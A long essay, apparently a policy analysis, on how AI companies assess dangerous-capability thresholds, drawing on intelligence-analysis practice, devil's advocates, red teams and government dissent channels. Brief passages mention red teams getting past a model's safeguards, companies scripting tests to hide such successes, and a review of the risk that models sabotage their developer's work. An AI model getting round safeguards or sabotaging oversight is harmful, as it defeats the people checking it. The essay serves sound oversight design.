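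Other companies had similar gaps. Google DeepMind supported its finding on Gemini 2.5 Pro and biological weapons with six multiple-choice results and no comparison with people. Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 did generally better than an older model on three simulated networks, and gave no scores. The older model had already beaten two of the three. Elicitation was also weak. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a model that had earlier scored 0.51 in METR's testing, though Anthropic noted that the two scores weren't directly comparable.

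The companies may have had good reasons that they didn't publish, and publishing some details would help an attacker. But a statement like "we would change our minds if the model scored above 60" would help an attacker very little.

Some later reports were better. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This rightly put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was below the High threshold. The GPT-6.2 safety document has a separate list of the tests behind each rating, so readers can at least see which scores to dispute.

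Other determinations came to depend on staff opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. In the system card, Anthropic admitted that the model now did too well on most of the automated tests for them to rule out this capability. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought that better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

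Asking these people was sensible, because few outsiders know what a junior researcher at Anthropic does all day. Anthropic also described the weakness of its tests more frankly than most companies do. But under Directive 203, an analyst who cites the survey needs to describe its possible bias. Employees may own shares in the company, and a "yes" could have brought in stricter safeguards. The survey also covered only sixteen people, so about one in six similar employees could disagree without any of them appearing in it.

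The yes-or-no form of the question is a bigger problem. Somebody who thinks there is a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher will answer "no", and so will somebody who thinks the chance is 1%. If all 16 people had put it at 40%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16. Anthropic could have asked each person for a probability and published the average and the range. It could also have chosen the people at random and asked a few outside researchers who had used the model the same question. Any follow-up questions should go to those who say "no" as well as those who say "yes", because rechecking only the unwelcome answers will make them rarer.

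### A determination that someone could prove wrong

Here is an invented determination in the style of many real ones:

> Following extensive testing, we do not believe that Heron provides significant uplift for biological misuse. We will continue to monitor this risk.

Nobody could prove this wrong. "Significant" has no definition, "do not believe" could mean a chance of 2% or 45%, and readers don't know which version of Heron the company tested. With the results from the failed biology test, an assessor following the directive might write this instead:

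> Heron (the March 3 version, with safeguards off) is unlikely (about 30%) to let novices complete our practice laboratory task at least twice as often as novices who use ordinary internet search. Seven assessors' separate estimates ranged from 10% to 55%. We have low confidence in this estimate because we have not yet tested Heron with novices, and brief training raised its score on our written test from 31 to 57, so the original score may understate its skill. We also assume that the harmless practice task is about as hard as the real one. If the practice task is harder, we have underestimated the risk. Our rules treat this threshold as reached unless the chance is below 10%, so our determination is "reached". By June 30 we will finish a trial with 200 novices. If those using Heron do not succeed at least twice as often as the others, this determination was wrong and we will publish a correction.

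The rewritten version reverses the determination, although the evidence hasn't changed. "We do not believe" honestly described a 30% chance, but most readers would have taken it to mean a much smaller one.

The trial can't prove the 30% wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Checking the assessors' probabilities would require collecting many of them and comparing them with what happened, as Mandel and Barnes did. But the trial can settle whether Heron doubles novices' success rate. An executive who wants "not reached" before the trial settles that has to either get the estimate lowered from 30% to under 10%, despite the seven estimates already on file, or openly ask for a looser rule.

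## Challenging the conclusion with red teams and devil's advocates

Seven separate estimates are harder to bias than one, but they don't help much if all seven assessors share a mistaken assumption. For instance, if Heron's practice task is much harder than the real one, all seven estimates will be too low, and averaging them won't fix that. Most of the errors about Iraq's weapons came from a shared mistaken assumption. An organization can guard against this by appointing a challenge team, which is told to argue against a conclusion or rebuild it from the evidence.

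The term "red team" causes confusion because intelligence agencies use it for a group that challenges a conclusion, while AI companies mostly use it for people who attack a model. It covers at least three jobs. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue the other side, whatever they believe. If a draft assessment concludes that Heron is below the threshold, the devil's advocate makes the best available case that Heron has reached it. A second team gets the same test records and writes its own assessment from scratch. Attackers target the system rather than the assessment, for example by tricking Heron into answering a forbidden request.

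A successful red-team attack provides new evidence that nobody can dismiss as a debating exercise. But red teamers don't check whether a conclusion follows from the results. A company could employ many of them and still have nobody who asks why a score of 31 on a biology test should mean "no significant uplift".

### What the experiments compared

Most of the experiments tested devil's advocates, usually on business problems. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan gave a company case to 120 MBA students in groups of four. Some groups worked toward a consensus. Others used devil's advocacy, in which two members wrote a plan and listed its assumptions, the other two criticized it, and the group revised it until all four could accept it. The remaining groups used "dialectical inquiry", in which the critics also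 built a rival plan on opposite assumptions.

Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of both kinds of arguing group higher than those of the consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to work together again.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found the same advantage among fast-advancing middle managers, studied over a longer period. The advantage seems to come from making better use of each member. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups that argued produced better recommendations than their average member. It is less clear which way of arguing works best. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions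 in the 1986 experiment, but devil's advocacy did so, though more slowly, in the 25 groups compared in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro).

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies also found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). However, many of those studies compared people who read an expert's plan and a critique of it with people who read only the plan, which is a weak test. As in the experiments on Heuer's technique, no participant had a boss who wanted a particular answer.

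In one of two experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared assigned advocates with dissenters who seemed sincere. Each participant discussed how much compensation to award in an injury case with other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants learned that two others agreed with them in favoring a low award. For some participants, another person argued for a high award. This dissenter always made the same arguments, but some participants believed the arguments were sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for them.

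Participants who heard the sincere dissenter thought more broadly about the case, while those who heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for the view they already held. In the other experiment, the researchers counted and graded the solutions people proposed, and sincere dissent again did better. It did better even than a devil's advocate who everyone knew held the assigned position, so assigning the role seems to weaken the argument. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

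Nemeth measured people's thoughts and ideas, not whether they reached the right answer. But a 2002 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, with 201 employees and managers, had a similar result. Groups tend to look for information that supports their first choice, and real disagreement at the outset did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

These results fit together reasonably well, because Schweiger and Schwenk compared having a devil's advocate with having little or no dissent, while Nemeth compared it with having someone who really disagreed. If one of Heron's assessors believes the draft is wrong, the company should put her on the challenge team. If everybody agrees with the draft, assigning a critic is better than having none.

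### Israel's standing critic

Israeli military intelligence has had a permanent devil's advocate for decades. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel after its military intelligence directorate had insisted that war was unlikely. The army then set up a small unit inside the directorate, nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely"), to dispute the directorate's assessments.

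The unit was well designed. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007), by a former head of the directorate's research division, describes the unit's officers as experienced and respected by the analysts. They wrote papers against the prevailing view and explored disasters that the defense establishment thought unlikely. Their memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and to all the major decision makers.

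On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. The army and the government had believed that fear of Israel was keeping Hamas quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the unit's head had challenged this consensus four times in the three weeks before the attack. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations. He sent this warning in notes to decision makers in the army and the government on September 21 and 26, and raised it at two intelligence meetings.

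This account comes from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, when he had good reason to stress his foresight. But so many people received the notes that he could hardly have invented them. The warning was also rather general, so a commander who believed a confrontation was coming might have prepared for rockets, not for thousands of men crossing the fence.

According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, superiors also ignored more specific warnings from junior analysts and border observers that Hamas was preparing a large attack. Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's attack plan almost a year earlier and dismissed it as aspirational. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) argues that the agencies deferred to assumptions and priorities set by the prime minister's office. It also notes that no evidence has emerged that political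 leaders knew about the plan.

The army had a unit for critical internal review, yet the Center for Israel Education (2025) reports that the army's own inquiry listed a lack of such review among the failures. In November 2025, a committee led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's investigations and concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence, according to Israel National News. Senior officers had warned during 2023 that Israel's deterrence was weakening, but the army had not changed its readiness or deployment.

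The committee judged two-thirds of the investigations incomplete or insufficient, according to The Jerusalem Post. It also left out the army's dealings with political leaders, and Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack, as Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* So no independent body has established what the recipients of the two notes did with them.

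One disaster isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and the unit may have corrected plenty of smaller errors in secret. Still, Israel had created the unit to catch exactly this kind of error. The critics had experience, access and an objection that was broadly right, but nobody had to act on it.

### Betts's objection

Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) argues that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, so reorganizing the analysts can't prevent intelligence failures. Betts accepted that a devil's advocate could voice an idea that nobody in the system believed, such as that Arab states would attack in 1973. But he expected the role to become a ritual. Decision makers would assume that the advocate objected only because it was his job, and might take false comfort from having heard every view.

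An advocate who raises a false alarm is less likely to be believed the next time. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an attack was more likely than it did that October, but no attack came in May. Betts heard from another scholar, Michael Handel, that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility over the May alarm and complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. In October he was right, but he couldn't persuade them.

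Suppose 5 of every 100 assessments are wrong. If an advocate objects to all 100, the objections carry no information, because a disputed assessment still has a 5% chance of being wrong. If a better advocate instead objects to 3 of the 5 wrong assessments and about 10 of the 95 sound ones, roughly 3 of those 13 objections, or 23%, are correct. A disputed assessment is then more than four times as likely to be wrong as an average one, so the objections are well worth having. But about three in four of them are still mistaken, and readers will remember the mistakes.

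Whether 23% is enough to act on depends on how much acting costs. Calling up an army's reserves is very expensive, and a general who does it unnecessarily will hesitate next time. Three more days of tests on Heron cost far less. This is probably the best reply to Betts for AI, because a company can respond to most objections by running another test, whereas Israel couldn't run a test to find out what Hamas intended.

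Another reply is to use the advocate rarely. American intelligence officials had considered this before Betts wrote. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes CIA director William Colby's attempt to create a challenge procedure after his own agencies also missed the 1973 attack. His staff's study, finished in November 1974, found that most of the managers interviewed opposed a permanent office. Some said that role-playing drives people to extreme positions. One official asked whether, once the advocate had made the case, they should "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it."

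In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, who worked under Colby, proposed a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only for unusually important papers, papers with clearly controversial judgments, or estimates that would do great damage if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby ever decided on it. According to the study, managers most readily accepted the versions of the idea that were least likely to make a difference.

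The Dutch military intelligence service has had a devil's advocate since 2008. Claver's *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence* gives the most encouraging account of a standing office of this kind. The team sees all the information, reports to the service's director and discusses its criticisms with the analysts. In its early years it completed dozens of reviews a year. When it began to assess whole departments, some of them treated it as management oversight, and support from the service's leadership kept it going. Claver holds the post himself and offers no measure of whether Dutch assessments became more accurate, so his account is better evidence that such an office can survive than that it improves assessments.

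### Team B

A second team can avoid the weakness of play-acting, since its members write what they believe. That makes it very important who chooses them.

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board asked for a rival analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. Critics had argued for some time that the CIA underestimated Soviet forces, and easing tensions with Moscow had become politically unpopular. CIA director William Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Government analysts formed the A teams, and Bush and a committee of the board picked outsiders for three B teams.

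Two of the B teams, on Soviet air defenses and missile accuracy, worked constructively and without publicity. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became famous as "Team B". It was assigned a military question but took on Soviet objectives in general. The team acknowledged in its report that the organizers had deliberately chosen members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Predictably, the team concluded that the agencies had been too complacent. Somebody soon leaked the report, and opponents of better relations with Moscow used it to support their case.

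Team B reasonably complained that American analysts tended to assume Soviet planners thought as they did, but many of its specific claims turned out to be wrong. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but according to Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of the episode, the Soviet Union had 235. The team also found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that one might exist anyway. Analysts made the same kind of argument about Iraq in 2002.

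In 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts from 1974 to 1986 and found that even these milder estimates had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its strategic forces. A second team could have been useful in 1976 if some of its members had suspected that the official estimate was too high. The Silberman–Robb commission made this criticism in 2005 when it recommended contrarian teams that would challenge assessments from every side, not just take a harder line.

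The successful B teams had narrow technical questions that they could answer at least partly from the evidence. Pipes's team had broadened its question to cover a whole government's intentions, which its members could judge mostly from their prior beliefs.

### The house in Abbottabad

By the spring of 2011, the CIA had been watching a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, for months. The agency thought a tall man who walked in its courtyard might be Osama bin Laden, but nobody had a clear photograph of his face. The lead analyst was about 95% sure it was him. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put the chance at 60% and told President Obama that the circumstantial case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had been stronger than this one.

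Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, wanted the evidence checked by people who had not spent months hunting for bin Laden. In late April he had a few analysts go through it again and consider who else might live in the compound. They thought bin Laden was still the most likely explanation, but their estimates were lower, and the lowest was about 40%.

Leiter gave Obama the lower figure at a meeting on April 28. Obama said he regarded the question as a coin toss. He approved the raid the next day, and bin Laden turned out to be in the house.

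Bin Laden's presence in the compound doesn't prove that the 40% estimate was wrong. The review did its job by giving Obama a less welcome estimate directly, before anyone could blend it into a consensus. He could then ask whether a raid deep inside Pakistan was worth it at 40% as well as at 95%, and he decided that it was. An AI company's chief executive should likewise be able to judge a release against both the main estimate of its risk and the dissenting one.

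The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Leiter's analysts had only a few days, and they were reinterpreting evidence that others had collected. No one seems to have wanted a particular number from them, either. Many officials hoped that bin Laden was there, but they knew a failed raid would be a catastrophe, so they had a strong interest in the truth. A company about to launch a product may have less interest in it, since a wrong finding of "not reached" might never come to light.

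### Refloating the fleet

In the summer of 2002, the attackers won too early in an American military war game called Millennium Challenge. Joint Forces Command ran the game, with about 13,500 people and a budget of $250 million, to try out new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy force, which represented a country in the Persian Gulf.

Van Riper expected the Americans to listen to his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle messenger. When the American fleet came close, he attacked it with many cruise missiles and small boats at once. By the usual count, he sank 16 warships within minutes, including an aircraft carrier.

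The organizers refloated the ships and carried on. They told Van Riper's side to expose its air defenses, so that the Americans could destroy them, and not to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper found that his staff were receiving instructions that contradicted his, and he stepped down partway through. The command's final report, which the public saw only years later, admitted that the organizers had restricted the enemy so much that the ending was scripted.

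There was a decent argument for restarting. Thousands of real soldiers had exercises scheduled for the following two weeks, and General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked whether they should have spent 13 days doing nothing. Some of the ships were also closer to shore than they might have been in wartime. But none of this justified presenting the scripted part as a test of the new methods. An accurate report would have described a heavy defeat, followed by a training exercise under different rules.

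AI companies face the same temptation with red teams that attack their models. If a red team gets around Heron's safeguards in two hours, the company should report that time, fix the hole and let the team continue. In a scripted test, the company would instead forbid the successful technique on the grounds that "real users wouldn't do that", then announce that the red team had failed. A company can guard against this by writing the red team's rules before the test starts and recording every later restriction and who requested it.

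### A challenge team for Heron

At least one AI company, Anthropic, already has a standing group of critics. The job of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which has existed since early 2024, includes looking for faults in the company's safety arguments. In October 2025 Anthropic published the team's review alongside a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. The team accepted the overall conclusion but questioned parts of the reasoning. Publishing the criticism was a good step, but the critics are employees, so their jobs depend on the company whose arguments they review.

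Suppose Heron's assessors spend two more weeks on the biology question and, nine days before the launch, lower their estimate of the chance that the model has crossed the threshold from 30% to 7%. That is below the company's limit of 10%, so the draft determination changes from "reached" to "not reached".

Neither the lead assessor nor the product chief should choose the people who review this draft. The board's independent directors could name a chair, who would draw three more members by lot from a list of qualified people who had no part in the assessment or the launch. A lottery makes it hard to pick members for their views, as happened with Team B. The assessor who originally said 55% should join the panel if she still disagrees, since she would argue sincerely. Any outsiders the chair brings in shouldn't depend on the company for their next contract.

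Every member would write down a probability before seeing the 7%, because people tend to shift their estimates toward a number they have already seen. They would then need everything the assessors had, including discarded runs, earlier drafts and the version of Heron without safeguards, plus a budget for their own tests. Otherwise they could end up like the CIA's contractors on the aluminum tubes, who saw only one side's material.

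The team should be free to attack any assumption, but it should not change the question the way Pipes's team did. It could start by asking which result justified the fall from 30% to 7%. If the main reason was that novices using Heron did badly on the practice task, the team could ask biologists who know both tasks how they compare. If the practice task turns out to be a good deal harder, the novices' failure is much less reassuring than the draft suggests.

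Colby's managers disagreed about whether a critic is more useful before the analysts write a paper or after they have a draft. Heron should use one at both stages. A day spent on the test plan in March could expose a bad practice task while it is still easy to replace. The main review should start when the results arrive. Nine days before a launch is late for a review, and the company should be willing to move the date if the team finds something.

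The challenge team should state, with each objection, what test result would settle it. This answers the official who asked what policymakers were supposed to do besides worry. Whoever signs the determination would have to accept the objection, run the test, or override the objection with written reasons, and the board would receive the whole exchange with the assessment. Israel's decision makers received two notes in September 2023 and apparently didn't have to answer either. If the challenge team puts the chance at 20% and the assessors stay at 7%, Heron's result is unclear, and the company's test plan treats an unclear result as "reached" for now.

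If a company did all this for every model and every risk, it would soon become the ritual that Betts predicted. Wilson's criteria suggest saving it for estimates close to the limit, perhaps between 3% and 30%, and for risks where a mistake could kill many people. The company should also draw a few other determinations at random, including some of "reached". Otherwise the team will only ever argue in one direction, and the people who want to launch could fairly complain.

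The team should keep a record, visible throughout the company, of how many objections it has raised and how many of them later tests have confirmed. Executives should be shown why three confirmed out of 13 is a better record than it sounds before they decide that the critics raise too many false alarms.

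## Carrying dissent to the people who decide

A challenge team can raise only the objections its members think of. Suppose a laboratory technician who helped run Heron's practice task discovers that one batch of chemicals had expired, so many of the novices would have failed however good Heron's advice was. She isn't on the challenge team, and her manager says it is too late to repeat the trial. She needs a dissent channel, a formal way for staff to send disagreement past their managers to the people who decide.

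### How a dissent channel works

Whoever sets up a channel has to decide who may file a dissent, who must read it, how soon they must reply, and whether the dissent goes to the decision-makers along with the assessment. The rules also need a penalty for managers who punish dissenters. A channel open only to employees won't help the technician if she works for a contractor, and a sixty-day deadline for replies is too long if the launch is nine days away.

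In 2020, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) compared dissent channels at six federal agencies. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* distinguishes channels that only report a disagreement to leaders from channels that resolve it. A reporting channel would deliver the technician's note to the chief executive, while a resolving channel would have someone check the chemicals and rule on whether the trial still counts. Resolving a disagreement takes longer and makes anonymity harder, because the investigators need to ask the technician questions.

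American agencies have made very different choices:

| Channel | Who may dissent | Who responds | When it reaches the decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department Dissent Channel | Employees who are US citizens | The secretary's policy planners, normally within 60 days | At any time, in confidence |
| Notes in intelligence estimates | Heads of intelligence agencies | Nobody has to | Inside the estimate |
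| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, non-concurrence | Staff working on a draft | Managers responsible for the draft | Before the decision |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, differing professional opinion | Employees and contractors | A senior manager, usually advised by a panel | After the decision |
| NASA formal dissent | Members of a project's team | Each level of management in turn | Before the decision |

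### The State Department since 1971

The oldest of the formal channels, at the US State Department, grew out of the Vietnam War. In 1970 more than 50 diplomats signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia, and President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that he fire them. The department kept them, and the following February it gave its officers a right to dissent, as Berndt and Holzer recount in *The State Department Dissent Channel*. That April the American consul in Dhaka, Archer Blood, let his staff cable Washington to protest against the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. American policy stayed the same, and Nixon had Blood recalled.

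Younger officers complained that the first rules didn't require anyone to act on a dissent. In December 1971 the secretary of state made his policy staff responsible for acting on dissents, according to the National Archives' *The Dissent Channel of the Department of State* (2017). Dissenters can now expect "serious, high-level review, and response", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*.

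Few diplomats use the State Department's Dissent Channel. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files and an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017. The record was 33, in 1977 under President Carter, though one prolific dissenter accounts for some of the messages from those years. In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, the journalist Kai Bird counted only five in a year under President Reagan, when many officers said they were afraid to file. American foreign policy is very unlikely to have improved enough in a few years to explain the drop, so the number of dissents seems to depend heavily on how leaders treat dissenters.

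Nobody has published a count of how often a dissent changed policy. Berndt and Holzer say that dissents have an impact, for example by prompting a review or shifting a timetable, but Holzer used to oversee the channel and most of the recent messages are secret. POGO found few public successes. In one, a 2013 message from the diplomat David Holmes about the confusing division of work on Afghanistan and Pakistan led the department to reassess its approach. Joseph Cassidy's case is more typical. He challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq and heard much later that his memo had merit, but "not enough to stop 'the train moving down the tracks.'"

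Large numbers of signatures haven't helped much either. Fifty-one diplomats called for a tougher policy on Syria in 2016. Secretary of State John Kerry met several of them and was reportedly sympathetic, but the policy didn't change. In 2017, more than 1,000 State Department employees objected to President Trump's first travel ban, and his press secretary said they "should either get with the program or they can go". A federal judge blocked the ban within days, in a lawsuit brought by two states.

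In the channel's hardest recent test, 23 embassy staff in Kabul warned in a cable on July 13, 2021, that the Afghan government could soon collapse, and urged a faster evacuation. The warning proved right when the Taliban took the city a month later. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later told senators that dissents had informed his thinking and his actions, but it is difficult to find a decision that the cable changed. The administration announced evacuation flights for Afghans on July 14, so it must have planned them before the cable arrived.

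The known cases suggest that the State Department did not strictly enforce its ban on reprisals for dissent, although its 1998 rules described the ban as "strictly enforced". In 1978 a grievance board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia, for his dissents. The board removed bad ratings from Purcell's file, but the ambassador stayed in office for three more years. In the 1990s the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, punished two subordinates who had used the dissent channel to oppose her on a visa. She received a reprimand and kept her job. Cassidy once advised a colleague not to file a dissent unless it was "the issue of her career".

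Conditions have probably got worse. *Survey finds low morale among U.S. diplomats after sweeping job cuts* (Kelemen, 2025) reports that the diplomats' association, AFSA, lost its bargaining rights under the second Trump administration, and that 98% of the more than 2,100 diplomats it surveyed reported low morale. AFSA opposes the cuts, and morale isn't the same as willingness to dissent. But its report on the survey, *At the Breaking Point*, also asks Congress to shield diplomats' advice from political retaliation. In October 2026 a group of former officials requested an investigation into news reports that diplomats up for promotion had to say how they voted. The State Department denied the reports, according to *The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate* (The Steady State, 2026).

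### Dissent inside the estimate

An American intelligence agency that disagrees with a joint estimate can put its own view in the text or a footnote, so anyone who receives the full estimate also receives the objection. But an individual analyst first has to persuade the head of her agency to object, and nobody has to respond to the objection.

Decision-makers also have to read the dissent. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its doubts about Iraq's nuclear program in the National Intelligence Estimate, but *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. One who did, Bob Graham, voted against the war.

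Dissenting agencies can have interests of their own. In September 1961 the joint US intelligence estimate put the Soviet Union's long-range missile launchers at 10 to 25. The Air Force, which wanted more American missiles, dissented with a figure of about 50. The true number was about four. Most estimates are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often dissenters are right.

Adding this kind of note to Heron's determination would take almost no work. If two of the seven assessors put the chance that Heron has crossed the biology threshold at 40%, the first paragraph can give their estimate and reasons, where an executive will see them.

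### The nuclear regulator's two processes

Disputes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, resemble Heron's more than diplomats' disputes do, because somebody can often check who is right. The agency created its process for differing professional opinions in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. An employee or contractor writes down an objection to an established position. Traditionally, a program manager then appoints a panel of at least three reviewers. One comes from a list the dissenter may supply, and if possible, none come from the chains of command involved. The panel and the dissenter agree on what the dispute is about. The panel can read internal documents and interview staff before it reports to a senior manager, who decides. Employees can appeal, but contractors can't. A dissenter who wants to stay anonymous can work through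 a colleague.

This process is thorough but slow. Reviewers in a 2000 NRC audit found that the agency was not resolving differing opinions on time and that people did not consider the process effective. The agency later set a target of 120 days, but most cases from 2005 to 2013 took 200 to 300 days.

*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case in which even a 120-day review of staff objections would have come too late. One of two emergency generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant exploded during a test. The reactor's license allowed it to run for 10 days with one generator, and the owner asked to extend that to 21 days and then to 62. The NRC agreed, and staff filed formal objections. A panel that met the 120-day target would have reported about two months after the extension ended.

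In 2006 the NRC added a process called non-concurrence, which lets staff object to a draft before anyone signs it. From 2010 to 2018, staff filed almost 15 non-concurrences a year, compared with a little over three differing professional opinions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* explains that anyone unhappy with the response to a non-concurrence can still file a differing professional opinion afterward. Heron's maker would do better to copy non-concurrence, because it would let staff object while the launch date can still change.

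The NRC publishes more about its dissents than the State Department does, and POGO found that it was not uncommon for NRC dissents to lead to changed or clarified policies. In 2019 an NRC employee appealed after managers rejected his dissent about reactor fuel. The agency's top career official commended him and promised several changes to its procedures.

The NRC (2014) was encouraged that only 15% of its staff would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion. But in a 2016 survey of people who had filed one, every respondent reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings or changed duties. The group was small, and its members were describing what they believed had happened. The NRC's report to Congress for fiscal 2025 lists no confirmed violations of whistleblower standards by supervisors. These findings could easily both be true, because a manager can leave someone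 off a working group without provably breaking a rule.

Fear of speaking up does the most harm when few people know about a problem. Suppose each person who knows about Heron's expired chemicals has an independent 20% chance of keeping quiet. If three people know, the chance that nobody speaks up is 0.8% (0.2³), but if only the technician knows, it is 20%. AI companies have good reasons to limit who sees their most dangerous test results, so they should worry more than most employers about staff being afraid to speak up.

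In March 2026 the NRC again revised its process for handling dissent, this time to cut how long each case takes, after a law and an executive order aimed at faster licensing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). A faster process would have helped the staff who objected at Palo Verde. But one way to save time, which an agency review recommended in 2018, is to let the decision-maker skip the panel. The manager whose position is in dispute may then end up reviewing it with less outside help.

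### NASA before and after *Columbia*

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked through three different channels for the military to photograph the damage in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had the request canceled after she could not find anyone with an official requirement for the pictures. The managers wanted evidence that the wing was in danger before they would ask for pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to get that evidence.

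One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, drafted an e-mail warning of grave danger and quoting the NASA safety posters that read "If it's not safe, say so". He showed the draft to a colleague but never sent it. He later told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. *Columbia* broke apart on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

After the accident, NASA adopted a formal process for dissent. A team member who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while recording the disagreement, or appeal. In an appeal, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their separate positions, and the dispute goes up through management, if necessary to NASA's administrator. Engineering and safety staff have their own chain of command, so a project manager can't order them to drop an objection.

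A dispute in June 2006 was an early test of these arrangements. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam could still come off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They wrote their objections on the flight certificate but didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* flew safely. This was an acceptable kind of override because the finding, the decision and the reasons were all on record.

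In 2024, when NASA and Boeing engineers disagreed about faulty thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule, NASA brought the capsule back empty and left its two astronauts on the space station for months. It landed without trouble, so we can't tell whether the caution saved anyone. But this time the engineers' doubts reached the people in charge and influenced their decision.

The process still depends on NASA's leaders. In July 2025, nearly 300 current and former employees, many of whom withheld their names, signed a public letter of dissent opposing budget cuts and any weakening of the separate safety chain.

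### The report Brian Jones couldn't read

Brian Jones, who objected to the 2002 dossier, led the British defence intelligence branch that analyzed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He came back from holiday that September to find his staff unhappy with the draft. Their superiors told them that a new report from MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, supported the draft's firm language. The report was so secret that neither Jones nor his experts could read it.

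Jones put his objection in writing on September 19. His chemical weapons specialist sent one of his own the next day. The heads of defence intelligence, who had read the report or knew what was in it, decided the report answered both objections, and they didn't pass them to the committee responsible for the dossier. Britain published the dossier four days later.

MI6 withdrew the secret report in July 2003 because its source was unreliable. Lord Butler's inquiry concluded that Jones had been right to raise his concerns, and that managers should have arranged for his experts to see the report instead of judging it themselves. Those experts might well have spotted the problem. According to the Chilcot inquiry, someone in MI6 later noticed that related reporting from the same source described glass containers of nerve agent much like those in the 1996 action film *The Rock*.

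Jones did almost everything a dissenter can do. He had the expertise, wrote to the right people before publication, and left a record that the inquiries later used. His objection failed because people who knew less about the subject could dismiss it with evidence he wasn't allowed to check.

AI companies could easily repeat this mistake. An executive might tell Heron's technician that a confidential biology study has already settled the matter, and the company may have a legitimate reason not to show it to her. In that case, someone with her expertise who had no part in the assessment should read the study and state in writing whether it answers her point.

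### Investigating a complaint of distortion

Analysts who suspect that someone is rewriting their work, not just disagreeing with it, can go to an inspector general or an ombudsman. In 2015, analysts at US Central Command, which ran the war against Islamic State, told the Pentagon's inspector general that their superiors were making the campaign look more successful than it was. In a survey that year, about 40% of the command's analysts who answered said someone had tried to distort or suppress their work.

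A task force of House Republicans agreed with the analysts in August 2016. The inspector general finished in early 2017 and did not find that anyone had falsified intelligence, but found that the suspicion was widespread and that managers had often failed to explain their edits. The Republicans had an obvious motive to embarrass the Obama administration in an election year. The inspector general was looking partly for intent, which is hard to prove when every change to a draft could be ordinary editing. Both answers came long after the president and his generals had used the reports.

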